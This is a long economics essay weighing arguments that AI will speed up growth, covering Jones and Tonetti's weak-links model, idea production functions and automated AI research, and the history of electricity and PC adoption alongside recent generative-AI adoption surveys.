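The formula also holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, which assumes that the people whose work AI takes over do nothing else. This assumption probably matters a great deal. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, labor in those jobs would double, and the gain would rise from 19 to 48 percent at σ = 0.3 and from 50 to 100 percent at σ = 0.5. Many accountants would be less productive than existing electricians if they took up that work, so the true gain is likely to fall in between.

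One third of GDP seems a reasonable guess for the work AI could affect. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40 percent of GDP, but projects that GDP will be only 1.5 percent higher by 2035. This is because it estimates what firms will gain as they adopt the technology, whereas the weak-links formula gives the gain if machines did the work perfectly and for free.

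### How much depends on σ

The gain from automating cognitive work is 11 percent when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.2, and 238 percent when it is 0.75. At σ = 1 or above, making even one task infinitely productive would make total output infinite. Anyone who uses the weak-links argument against a high forecast therefore needs good evidence that σ is low.

Nobody has measured σ directly for the whole economy, so Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms swap capital for labor. The preferred average in one review of many such studies is 0.3, and two recent papers find ranges of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates should be higher than σ, because firms can also respond to a change in costs by handing whole tasks to machines, which makes capital and labor look easier to swap.

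They also point to spending on computers. If σ is below 1, something that becomes abundant gets cheap so fast that people spend a smaller share of their income on it. The share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power kept growing enormously. This is decent evidence that σ is below 1, at least for computing. It doesn't show whether σ is 0.2 or 0.7, and the data are too old to reflect most of the recent spending on AI.

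The preferred value has also kept falling. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5, a common choice in earlier research, in the January 2026 version of their paper and 0.3 in the March version. The blog Bayesian Investor reports a value of 0.2 from a later version, which also fits the result in Jones's essay. Over those revisions, the implied gain from automating cognitive work fell from 50 percent to 11 percent. None of these values is unreasonable, but an estimate that can change more than fourfold within a year can't rule out much.

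σ may also change. People may find new ways to use what AI makes cheap in place of what it doesn't, such as a video consultation instead of a clinic visit. The estimates of σ come from an economy without cheap thinking, so the Lucas critique applies to them too.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to work out how much past growth came from automation. They divide TFP growth into two parts:

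TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (growth in machine productivity − growth in human productivity)

The baseline covers growth from people getting better at their tasks and from every other source except better machines. In American private business, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Machines improved at their tasks an estimated 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, at least. Capital earned 35 percent of income on average, so this faster improvement contributed about 1.3 points a year. Subtracting that from TFP growth leaves a baseline slightly below zero.

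Better machines help only with the tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of all tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They also consider what would have happened if firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become extremely cheap, and capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost zero instead of 42 percent. Further improvements to machines would then have done very little, and at least 87 percent of total factor productivity growth would have disappeared.

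Estimates of automation's contribution to past growth depend on what counts as automation. A firm switches to a machine when it becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves no money. The benefit comes later, as the machine keeps improving, so automation contributed nothing to growth if only the switch counts. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), which summarizes a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

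The start date also matters. Jones and Tonetti find that stopping automation in 1987 would have removed 50 to 57 percent of growth in motor vehicles, retail and software, while stopping it in 1950 would have removed only 28 percent in agriculture.

The estimates of how much work machines did in each year come from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but used OpenAI's Deep Research tool instead. For each industry, they asked it to list tasks that were essential in 1950 and still are, and that people could in principle do. They then asked what fraction of each task machines performed in various years, and averaged the answers. Their published prompt for the car industry still includes an instruction to consider what fraction of farms had automated the task.

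This matters more because the results are sensitive to it. With the March estimates, changing σ from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the lost growth from 57 to 134 percent. A figure above 100 percent means that TFP would have fallen without further automation. Jones and Tonetti also test what happens if tasks moved to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. The minimum advantage of machines over people then drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, so the calculation no longer implies that automation must have contributed much. They give no figure for lost growth in that case, but it would be a few percent at most. In January, with σ at 0.5, the same test still gave a loss of at least 45 percent. Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

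The 87 percent figure is therefore uncertain, but the general picture is plausible, and it weakens the first premise. If the ChatGPT estimates are right, earlier machines together took over more than 70 percent of the tasks that people were still doing in 1950, although each machine replaced people in only a few tasks. Growth in income per person stayed near 2 percent a year throughout. Replacing most human work slowly is therefore not enough to make growth accelerate.

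Optimists can use the same accounting to argue that if automation drove most past growth, faster automation should bring faster growth. In the model, as long as capital's share of income stays constant, raising the yearly rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks by one percentage point adds 1/(1−σ) points to growth, or about 1.4 points at σ = 0.3. That rate has historically been about 1.7 percent, which halves the share of tasks left to people about every 40 years. If the share halved every ten years instead, growth would be about 7 points higher.

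### The tasks that machines still can't do

Progress on cognitive tasks has been very fast. The Gradient's essay, written when GPT-4 was the newest model, expressed doubt that companies could make language models much larger or more capable. In his 2026 slides, Jones notes that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on a two-hour coding exam at Anthropic. But jobs consist of many tasks, and an exam tests only some of them. Jones uses radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton argued that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they are paid more, because they do more than read scans.

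The second premise is weaker for physical work. Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots* finds that robotics is developing more gradually than chatbots. One reason may be Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. Human walking, vision and dexterity evolved over millions of years, but mathematical ability has had very little time to evolve.

Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labor by about 2030, and thinks this explains nearly all of its disagreement with Jones about growth. It argues that robots now learn well enough that progress depends mainly on ordinary hardware engineering. This may be right, but similar forecasts have a bad record. The Gradient cites a review of 31 predictions about self-driving cars made by industry insiders since 1960, in which all 27 that had come due were wrong. An error repeated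 that often comes partly from the forecasters and not only from the technology, so it seems fair to be somewhat skeptical of predicted dates for general-purpose robots.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades. Their examples include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. If such tasks make up 5 percent of costs and machines can never do them, then with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, infinite productivity in all other tasks raises output to only 3.6 times its current level. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5 percent a year, which they say they chose "via introspection".

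It matters whether the remaining tasks are essential. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a strict definition of a bottleneck, which is roughly a task for which output can grow without limit only if the task does too, or if a little more of it becomes worth an unlimited amount. A single physical bottleneck that no amount of computing power can automate is enough to keep people at work. Electrical work might qualify, but professional sport almost certainly doesn't, since an economy could produce vastly more of other things without more football. Jones and Tonetti's model treats every task as essential, so it probably overstates how many tasks can hold growth back.

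Inputs other than labor can also limit output. Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once machines do all the necessary human work, and that energy and similar constraints then take over. That seems only half right, because σ still matters if another essential input is fixed. Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources. If a fixed, essential input other than labor accounts for 5 percent of costs, the same formula applies and output still can't exceed 3.6 times its current level at σ = 0.3. Energy supply can expand, so it would slow growth rather than cap it. But replacing labor alone isn't enough to make Y = BK hold.

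### Replies to the weak-links objection

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out much of what is new about AI. In the model, a new idea improves productivity across all tasks, but Coey expects firms to direct innovation at the bottlenecks because doing so pays best. The model also implies this incentive. Once the automated tasks cost almost nothing, nearly all spending goes to the remaining tasks, and making those 1 percent more productive raises total output by about 1 percent.

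*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, reaches a similar conclusion in a model where machines get better at tasks as they collect data. If σ is below 1, capital flows toward the tasks with the least data, and machines keep taking over more tasks. A low σ limits what firms gain from automating only some tasks, but it also gives them a reason to automate the rest. If tasks are very easy to substitute for one another, capital can instead concentrate in the few tasks that machines already do well.

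But bottlenecks have long been profitable to solve. The Gradient's essay notes that health care and education have, for decades, grown more expensive relative to goods such as televisions and food, because they depend heavily on labor and have been hard to make more efficient. The historical automation rate of 1.7 percent a year already reflects past efforts to solve such bottlenecks. Coey's reply therefore works only if AI makes them easier to solve, as well as more rewarding. AI might do so, since a model that learns many tasks could spare firms the cost of designing a separate machine for each one.

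Another of Coey's suggestions is to count AI systems as digital workers. The output of a task would then be

task output = a × machines + b × people + c × digital workers

where a, b and c measure how productive each is at that task. Companies could increase the number of digital workers through investment, while the number of people grows slowly. This would relieve the shortage of labor that holds growth back in Jones and Tonetti's model.

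Mathematically, though, a digital worker is another kind of machine, because investment creates both and both can fully replace a person at a task they can do. Adding digital workers changes the result only if they are good at tasks that other machines do badly, which is already the second premise. The idea of digital workers is most useful for showing how quickly the economy could change if that premise is true. A company that wants a thousand more accountants could copy software instead of training people for years.

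Coey also objects that the model treats people and machines as substitutes at each task, when they often work together. An electrician with an AI assistant might finish a job in half the time. If AI raised people's productivity at the remaining tasks by 3 percent a year instead of 0.5 percent, those tasks would hold growth back far less, even if machines never took them over. This seems the most promising of his suggestions because it doesn't require AI to do any job completely.

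The gains in the table also assume that the set of automated tasks never changes after the initial jump. That set has grown for decades, and each further step raises output more than the last. At σ = 0.5, moving from 50 to 75 percent of costs doubles output, and so does moving from 90 to 95 percent. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates slowly for decades as more tasks are automated. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues shows that growth could even become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. But the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate, so the pace depends on how quickly people, or AI itself, can invent ways to do so.

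## The argument that AI automates invention

Machines will take over the hardest remaining tasks sooner if they can also invent. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing. Breeders used the method to produce a good variety for one region and had to repeat it for each new one, so farmers in Alabama got suitable seed years after farmers in Iowa.

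In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) apply the idea to deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. They compare it to the optical lens, which improved people's sight in spectacles but probably mattered more in microscopes and telescopes. Deep learning could help research in almost any field with enough data, whereas corn breeding helps only with crops. Unlike an electric motor, it may also help design its own successor.

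The argument has four premises:

1. New ideas are the source of long-run growth in income per person.
2. AI can do research tasks that now need people, including deciding what to try.
3. New ideas then increase the amount of research, because they lead to better AI or to more output that can pay for research.
4. This feedback is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

If all four premises hold, growth accelerates. Few growth economists dispute the first. Benjamin Jones, in *AI in Research & Development*, says AI's influence on research is arguably its most important economic effect, because it could change the rate of growth. The dispute is mostly about the second and fourth premises.

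### How fast ideas arrive

Economists describe the arrival of new ideas with an idea production function:

rate of new ideas = q × R^λ × Q^φ

Q is the stock of existing ideas, and R is research effort, measured in researchers or spending. The constant q sets how productive research is overall.

The exponent λ measures how much doing more research at once raises the rate of new ideas. It is unrelated to the λ in the forecasters' updating rule. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling research raises the rate by only 41 percent, because many researchers duplicate each other's work.

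The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, old ideas make new ones easier to find, as calculus did in physics. If φ is negative, each new idea takes more work because people have already found the easy ones.

Dividing both sides by Q gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth of ideas = q × R^λ / Q^(1−φ)

Even if φ is 0, growth slows when research effort stays the same, because the same number of new ideas each year is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. If φ is −2, the denominator is Q³, so each doubling of the stock cuts the growth rate to an eighth unless research effort rises eightfold.

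The best-known evidence on φ comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the amount of research behind it, and found that it was falling nearly everywhere they looked. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites this result against models in which research never has diminishing returns.

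Jones and Tonetti take their values, λ = 1 and φ = −2, from the same study. Effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.5 percent a year. With these values, ideas grow a third as fast, or 1.8 percent a year, which is close to the long-run growth of American incomes.

### When feedback becomes acceleration

So far, research effort has come from outside the equation. Suppose instead that new ideas raise research effort, and that 1 percent more ideas leads to ε percent more research. Growth then speeds up without any outside help if

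λ × ε > 1 − φ

With λ = 1 and φ = −2, the feedback lasts only if each 1 percent increase in ideas raises research by more than 3 percent. If research rises by less than that, the feedback raises growth for a while and then fades.

Feedback alone isn't new. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips have long powered the tools engineers use to design the next chips. That loop helped chips improve for decades, yet chip companies still had to keep hiring more researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever today's output becomes tomorrow's input. Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to speed up its own progress with no growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion, in its strict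 sense, means that capabilities become infinite in finite time. Evidence of a feedback loop is easy to find, but it doesn't establish either of the other two.

AI research may be the field most likely to cross the threshold. Once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so ε is about 1. Progress in software then accelerates only if software's φ is above 0, which is well above the −2 for the whole economy.

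The usual test divides the rate at which algorithms have improved by the rate at which research inputs have grown. The equivalent ratio for the whole economy is about one third, because 5.5 percent more research each year has produced roughly 1.8 percent more ideas. Software progress can accelerate on its own only if the ratio for software is above 1.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that software doesn't have to cross the threshold alone. Progress in one area of research can speed up research in another, and higher output can pay for more research everywhere. In an invented example, 1 percent better software brings 1 percent more software research, but 1.2 percent is needed to sustain the loop, so it fades. If better software also helps engineers design better chips, and those chips add another 0.3 percent to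 the research AI can do, the total is 1.3 percent and progress accelerates.

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, software research becomes fully automated, as does 5 percent of research in other fields, and output becomes infinite within six years. Real output can't be infinite, so the result is best read as very fast growth until output reaches some limit that the model leaves out. The simulation is good evidence that small amounts of automation outside software could matter a lot. But it assumes full automation of software research, so it doesn't show when AI will be able to do all of that work.

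In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research group Forethought gives its judgment of the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The two chip loops have better odds but are probably slower, because companies have to build factories and equipment first.

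Growth could also take off without help from research if machines did all the work of production, as in the Y = BK economy. According to Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed models of AI and growth, automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone. This weakens the claim that invention is the decisive difference between AI and earlier technologies, though it supports the wider case for faster growth.

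### Whether a million AI researchers can work at once

The equation assumes that every doubling of research speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right when the number of researchers is very large. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and then start again with what they had learned.

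More computers allow more experiments at once, but they don't shorten an experiment whose later steps depend on earlier ones. Trammell adds that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell therefore adds a limit, which better tools can raise, on how much research can usefully happen at once. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises somewhat more slowly, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary steady growth, automated research may bring a higher growth rate that never accelerates further. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents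 stop helping.

Counting AI researchers as if they were all alike is a related problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. It calls this implausible and separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how cheaply it does them. This seems an improvement, because a company that makes a mediocre AI researcher ten times cheaper can run ten times as many for the same money, but they may still be unable to think of the important experiments.

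### Two simulations of the future

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti add the idea production function to the weak-links model. A fixed share of output goes to research, and the resulting ideas make both machines and people more productive, though machines gain much more. This starts what Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel, in which firms hand more tasks to machines, output rises, and research spending rises with it.

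The March 2026 paper simulates two cases, both starting in 2020. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of American private business, where machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth in income per person then reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Jones showed a later run with higher numbers in his May 2026 slides.

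| Simulated outcome | March paper | May slides |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues past patterns: income per person above trend in 2040 | 3% | 4% |
| AI continues past patterns: income per person above trend in 2060 | 13% | 15% |
| Whole economy like computers: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Whole economy like computers: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Whole economy like computers: income per person relative to trend in 2040 | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

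In the January version, Jones and Tonetti estimated the gains from continuing past patterns at 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. The slow case has therefore changed little between versions, while the fast case has moved by more than three percentage points in about a month. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor still considers the 13 percent too low and expects at least 30 percent by 2040.

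The fast-case simulation begins with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the American economy's actual rate, so its dates of 2030 and 2040 are already too early as forecasts. It is better read as showing that an economy would take about ten years to reach 6 percent growth, and twenty to approach 10 percent, after it began to behave like the computer industry. Income would become infinite before the fortieth year unless some essential tasks always needed people.

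The two cases differ so much because the first falls just short of the threshold, which is 3 when φ = −2, while the second is far above it. In the long run, 1 percent more ideas raises income per person by about 2.9 percent in the first case and 6.2 percent in the second, and research spending rises in step with income.

Being just short has odd consequences. Growth in the first case slowly heads for 19 percent a year, because a growing population keeps adding to output and so to research. The formula for this long-run rate is

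long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth of 1 percent a year and Φ is the strength of the feedback divided by the threshold, here 0.95. If Φ were 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9 percent instead of 19. The data can't pin Φ down that precisely, so the 19 percent deserves little weight. The slow rise over the next few decades depends much less on it.

### Earlier research tools

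The steady growth since 1870 counts against this argument too. In the passage that Conversable Economist quotes, Charles Jones notes that better scientific instruments had already automated some research tasks. Computers did an enormous amount of calculation that scientists once did by hand, but people still had to decide, as Jones puts it, "what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test".

The objection is strong against the claim that growth will jump because AI does part of a scientist's job, but weaker against the argument that AI could automate all of invention. Growth may have stayed steady because earlier tools kept it from slowing, and falling research productivity supports that explanation. As long as people do one essential step, research can grow only as fast as their number and skill at that step allow. If AI took over that step too, research could grow as fast as companies could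 add computers. No earlier tool came close to automating every step, so the historical record doesn't show what would happen.

Jones and Tonetti also hold λ and φ constant, whatever AI can do. Coey doubts that they will stay constant, arguing that AI could raise φ by making it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work, and raise λ by helping them explore possible hypotheses more efficiently.

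The reply about φ could matter a great deal, because the first simulation is so near the threshold. Raising φ from −2 to −1.8 would lower the threshold from 3 to 2.8 and take the economy across it. Crossing it so narrowly would hardly change growth over the next few decades, though, and a large effect would require a much larger rise in φ. Online databases and search engines also made earlier work easier to find, yet research productivity kept falling. The estimate of −2 already includes their effect, so AI would have to help considerably more than they did.

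The reply about λ is less convincing. Jones and Tonetti already set λ at 1, which means no research is wasted through duplication. A higher value would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Choosing better experiments seems more likely to raise q, the productivity of research at any scale. Trammell's limit on simultaneous work would tend to lower λ once there are very many AI researchers.

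Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas. A better AI algorithm and a better car seat both add to it in the same way, so the model can't represent AI that improves AI in particular. This is probably its most important omission, and Davidson and colleagues address it. Their result depends on software research having much weaker diminishing returns than research in general, so the disagreement between the two papers is largely about whether AI research is a special case.

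### What AI could do in research by late 2026

A new idea affects growth only after someone discovers it, others test it and turn it into something that works, and firms use it widely enough to raise output per hour. Two tests from 2026 measured how well AI can find and try out new ideas in one field, AI research.

The ability to choose experiments matters most for the second premise, because choosing them is the step Jones says people still have to do. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this ability on eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote all the code. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours, within a limit of 120 hours in total.

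Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same job with the same assistant. They compared each of 20 AI models with the best human attempt at each problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to get equally good results. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

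This is good evidence that AI can now choose experiments well on problems of this kind. Whether progress is accelerating is much less clear. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final results, they found a doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. The models are reaching expert results much faster, but the quality of their final results is improving at the same pace as before. The problems were also designed to give quick feedback and be easy to score, and much of science does not work that way.

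The idea production function gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a gain. Suppose all research became 2.3 times as effective at once and stayed that way, with λ = 1, φ = −2 and other research effort still doubling every 13 years. The stock of ideas would end up about 32 percent larger than otherwise. Idea growth would be about 1.3 percentage points a year higher over the first 13 years, and then the effect would fade. That would be a bigger boost than most economists forecast from AI, but explosive growth would require research efficiency to keep rising. The estimate also assumes that a result from eight AI problems holds in every field of research.

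AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that tests with easily checked answers cover only a narrow part of research, and describes two cases without such answers. AI agents worked for six days on the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge rivals to their own work harshly. Still, these results are more compatible with Jaffe and Sherburn's than they first seem. A model can be excellent at improving a score on a problem someone else has set but poor at an open question, which has no score to improve. The weak-links argument also applies within research, where open questions seem to be the weak link for now.

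Outside AI research, testing may be the bigger obstacle, because firms can't use a hypothesis until someone has tested it. Testing slows some fields far more than others. A program can check a mathematical proof, and software engineers can try an idea in minutes, but a trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks has to last long enough for some patients to have them. Better simulations might replace some experiments, and robots could run others around the clock, but AI can't make heart disease develop faster. Software research could therefore speed up long before research in medicine or energy does, and ideas that pass testing still raise productivity only once firms adopt them.

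## The argument that AI spreads faster because the digital infrastructure exists

Critics of the discount argument also expect AI to avoid the long delays that held back electricity and computers. Electricity needed power stations, wires and new factories, but office workers can open an AI system in a browser on the computers they already have. In *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, a report for a technology industry association, Wagener (2025) states that each general-purpose technology has spread faster than the one before. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) expects AI to show up in productivity data after five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers. Messer runs an AI company, so he has some interest in predicting a short delay.

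For the argument to work, three things have to be true:

1. The gains from earlier technologies came late mainly because people first had to build networks and rebuild factories.
2. AI reaches its users through phones, computers, cloud services and software they already have.
3. Nothing else that AI needs will take nearly as long to put in place.

Most people clearly own the devices. It is less clear how much of the delay with earlier technologies came from missing infrastructure, and what else AI needs.

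### Why factories took decades to electrify

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David used the history of the dynamo, or electric generator, to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes his main explanation for electricity's delay, that owners lost money if they replaced factories that still worked. At first they kept the old shafts and belts and changed only what turned them. Later many adopted "group drive", in which one motor ran a short shaft for several machines, before giving each machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) traces this shift from 1880 to 1930 and concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same equipment and workers.

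Part of the extra output came from being able to rearrange the factory floor. Factories without overhead shafts could also be lighter and have a single story, and owners could change one department without stopping the whole plant, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Electricity's share of factory power in the United States rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Manufacturing TFP, which had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s.

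Missing infrastructure explains part of the delay. Power from the grid became much cheaper only after about 1914, as utilities built large central stations and regional networks. But David and Wright call it a mistake to blame the delay on supply alone, because owners also waited for their old plants to wear out. They also cite changes in the labor market that had little to do with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 percent relative to prices within a decade, and firms began to hire steadier and better-educated workers, who suited the new plants.

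This history complicates the claim that existing infrastructure speeds up AI's economic impact. Early electric motors also used existing infrastructure, the shafts that factories already had. Keeping the shafts made motors cheap to adopt, but it also kept owners from the larger gains. An AI assistant in an unchanged office may be similarly limited. If a clerk drafts a letter in half the time but the letter then waits three days for approval, the customer receives it hardly any sooner.

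Faster diffusion doesn't guarantee larger gains. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937. The speed of diffusion mostly determines how many years a given gain takes, and the boost to growth ends once the gain is complete.

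David and Wright themselves warned against using the dynamo's history to predict how computers would spread, because that spread depended on business and policy decisions nobody had yet made. The same caution applies to AI.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay in past cases was in the statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the problem in 2021 as a productivity J-curve, which Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Fed, has since applied to AI. When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology, it also spends heavily on redesigning jobs, training staff and cleaning up data. These efforts are a kind of investment, but statisticians mostly don't count them as output:

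measured output = total output − unmeasured investment

In a hypothetical example, a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a month. For three years, it has ten of them redesign the work instead. Measured output falls from 100 units a month to 90, so productivity seems to drop by 10 percent, although nobody is working any worse. In the fourth year, the ten return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise output to 106. Measured productivity rises by almost 18 percent that year, but the lasting gain over the original 100 units is 6 percent.

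The J-curve is therefore a reason both not to dismiss AI over weak early data and not to treat the first strong year as a new trend.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, thinks American firms are now at several points on the curve. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he describes three groups. Some firms have hired people to explore AI without increasing their output. Most have not adopted it on any real scale. Perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and become much more productive.

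### How fast people have taken up AI

The best evidence on adoption comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which polls about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, copied the wording of the government surveys that tracked personal computers (PCs) from 1984 so they could compare PCs, the internet and generative AI at the same age. They date PCs from the IBM PC in 1981, the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The paper's later journal version revised the 2024 figures, and the newest figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

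| Technology | Time since launch | People using it | Workers using it on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 3 years | 20% | 25% |
| PC | 22 years | 70% | – |
| Internet | 2 years | 20% | – |
| Internet | 7 years | 60% | – |
| Generative AI | 2 years | 45% | at least 27% |
| Generative AI | almost 4 years | 60.8% | 40.5% |

Generative AI took less than four years to reach a level of use that the internet reached in seven. At work, it spread three times as fast as the PC, according to the tracker. Its lead over the PC was largest outside work, where 34 percent of people used AI after two years, compared with 5 percent who had used a PC after three. Bick and colleagues suggest that cost explains much of this, since PCs were expensive and many AI products are free.

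Existing devices have sped up AI adoption, but the low cost of trying AI also makes the adoption figures weaker evidence of its value. A firm that bought PCs in 1984 must have expected them to be very useful, whereas someone can try a chatbot out of mild curiosity.

The rise has also slowed. St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) put overall use at 54.6 percent that August, up 10 points in a year, and over the following year it rose by about 6 points. Use at work reached 45.2 percent in May 2026, as Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported, and then fell back to 40.5 percent in August. That drop looks too large for sampling error alone, though one quarter doesn't make a trend. Other surveys disagree about the direction, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting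 AI and related technologies?*

Counting users also doesn't show how little most of them use AI. A Gallup study found that 28 percent of American employees use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). The next table lists survey results in order from access to intensive use. The surveys sample somewhat different groups, but the differences between the rows are far too large for that to matter.

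| Measure, United States | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age adults with internet access at home, 2022 | 97% | Bick and colleagues |
| Working-age adults who use generative AI, August 2026 | 60.8% | Harvard University |
| Workers who use it for their job, August 2026 | 40.5% | Harvard University |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly, 2026 | 28% | Chalfant |
| Work hours spent using generative AI, August 2026 | 5.3% | Harvard University |
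| Work hours saved by it, August 2026 | 2.1% | Harvard University |

Infrastructure explains why the first number is so high, and probably why the second could rise so quickly, but not why AI accounts for only about one work hour in twenty. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use generative AI, but no task has a rate above 70 percent. Use varies widely even among people in nearly identical jobs, who presumably have similar computers, so something other than equipment must be keeping many of them from using it.

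One of their results supports the optimists. Workers with more experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, and those who use it for one task are more likely to try it on others. If the main obstacle is the initial effort of learning to use AI, workers who have learned should extend it to more tasks without further encouragement.

Firms lag behind their employees in using AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

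### The internet's head start on telephone lines

The internet also spread over existing infrastructure. In the 1990s most households that went online used the telephone line they already had, so they needed only a computer, a modem and a contract with a provider. The share of Americans using the internet rose from about 20 to 60 percent in five years.

Existing telephone lines let people get online sooner, and they were fast enough for email and simple web pages. They were too slow for video or for running a company's software from a distant data center. Those uses had to wait for broadband and depended on new cables, equipment and ways of working.

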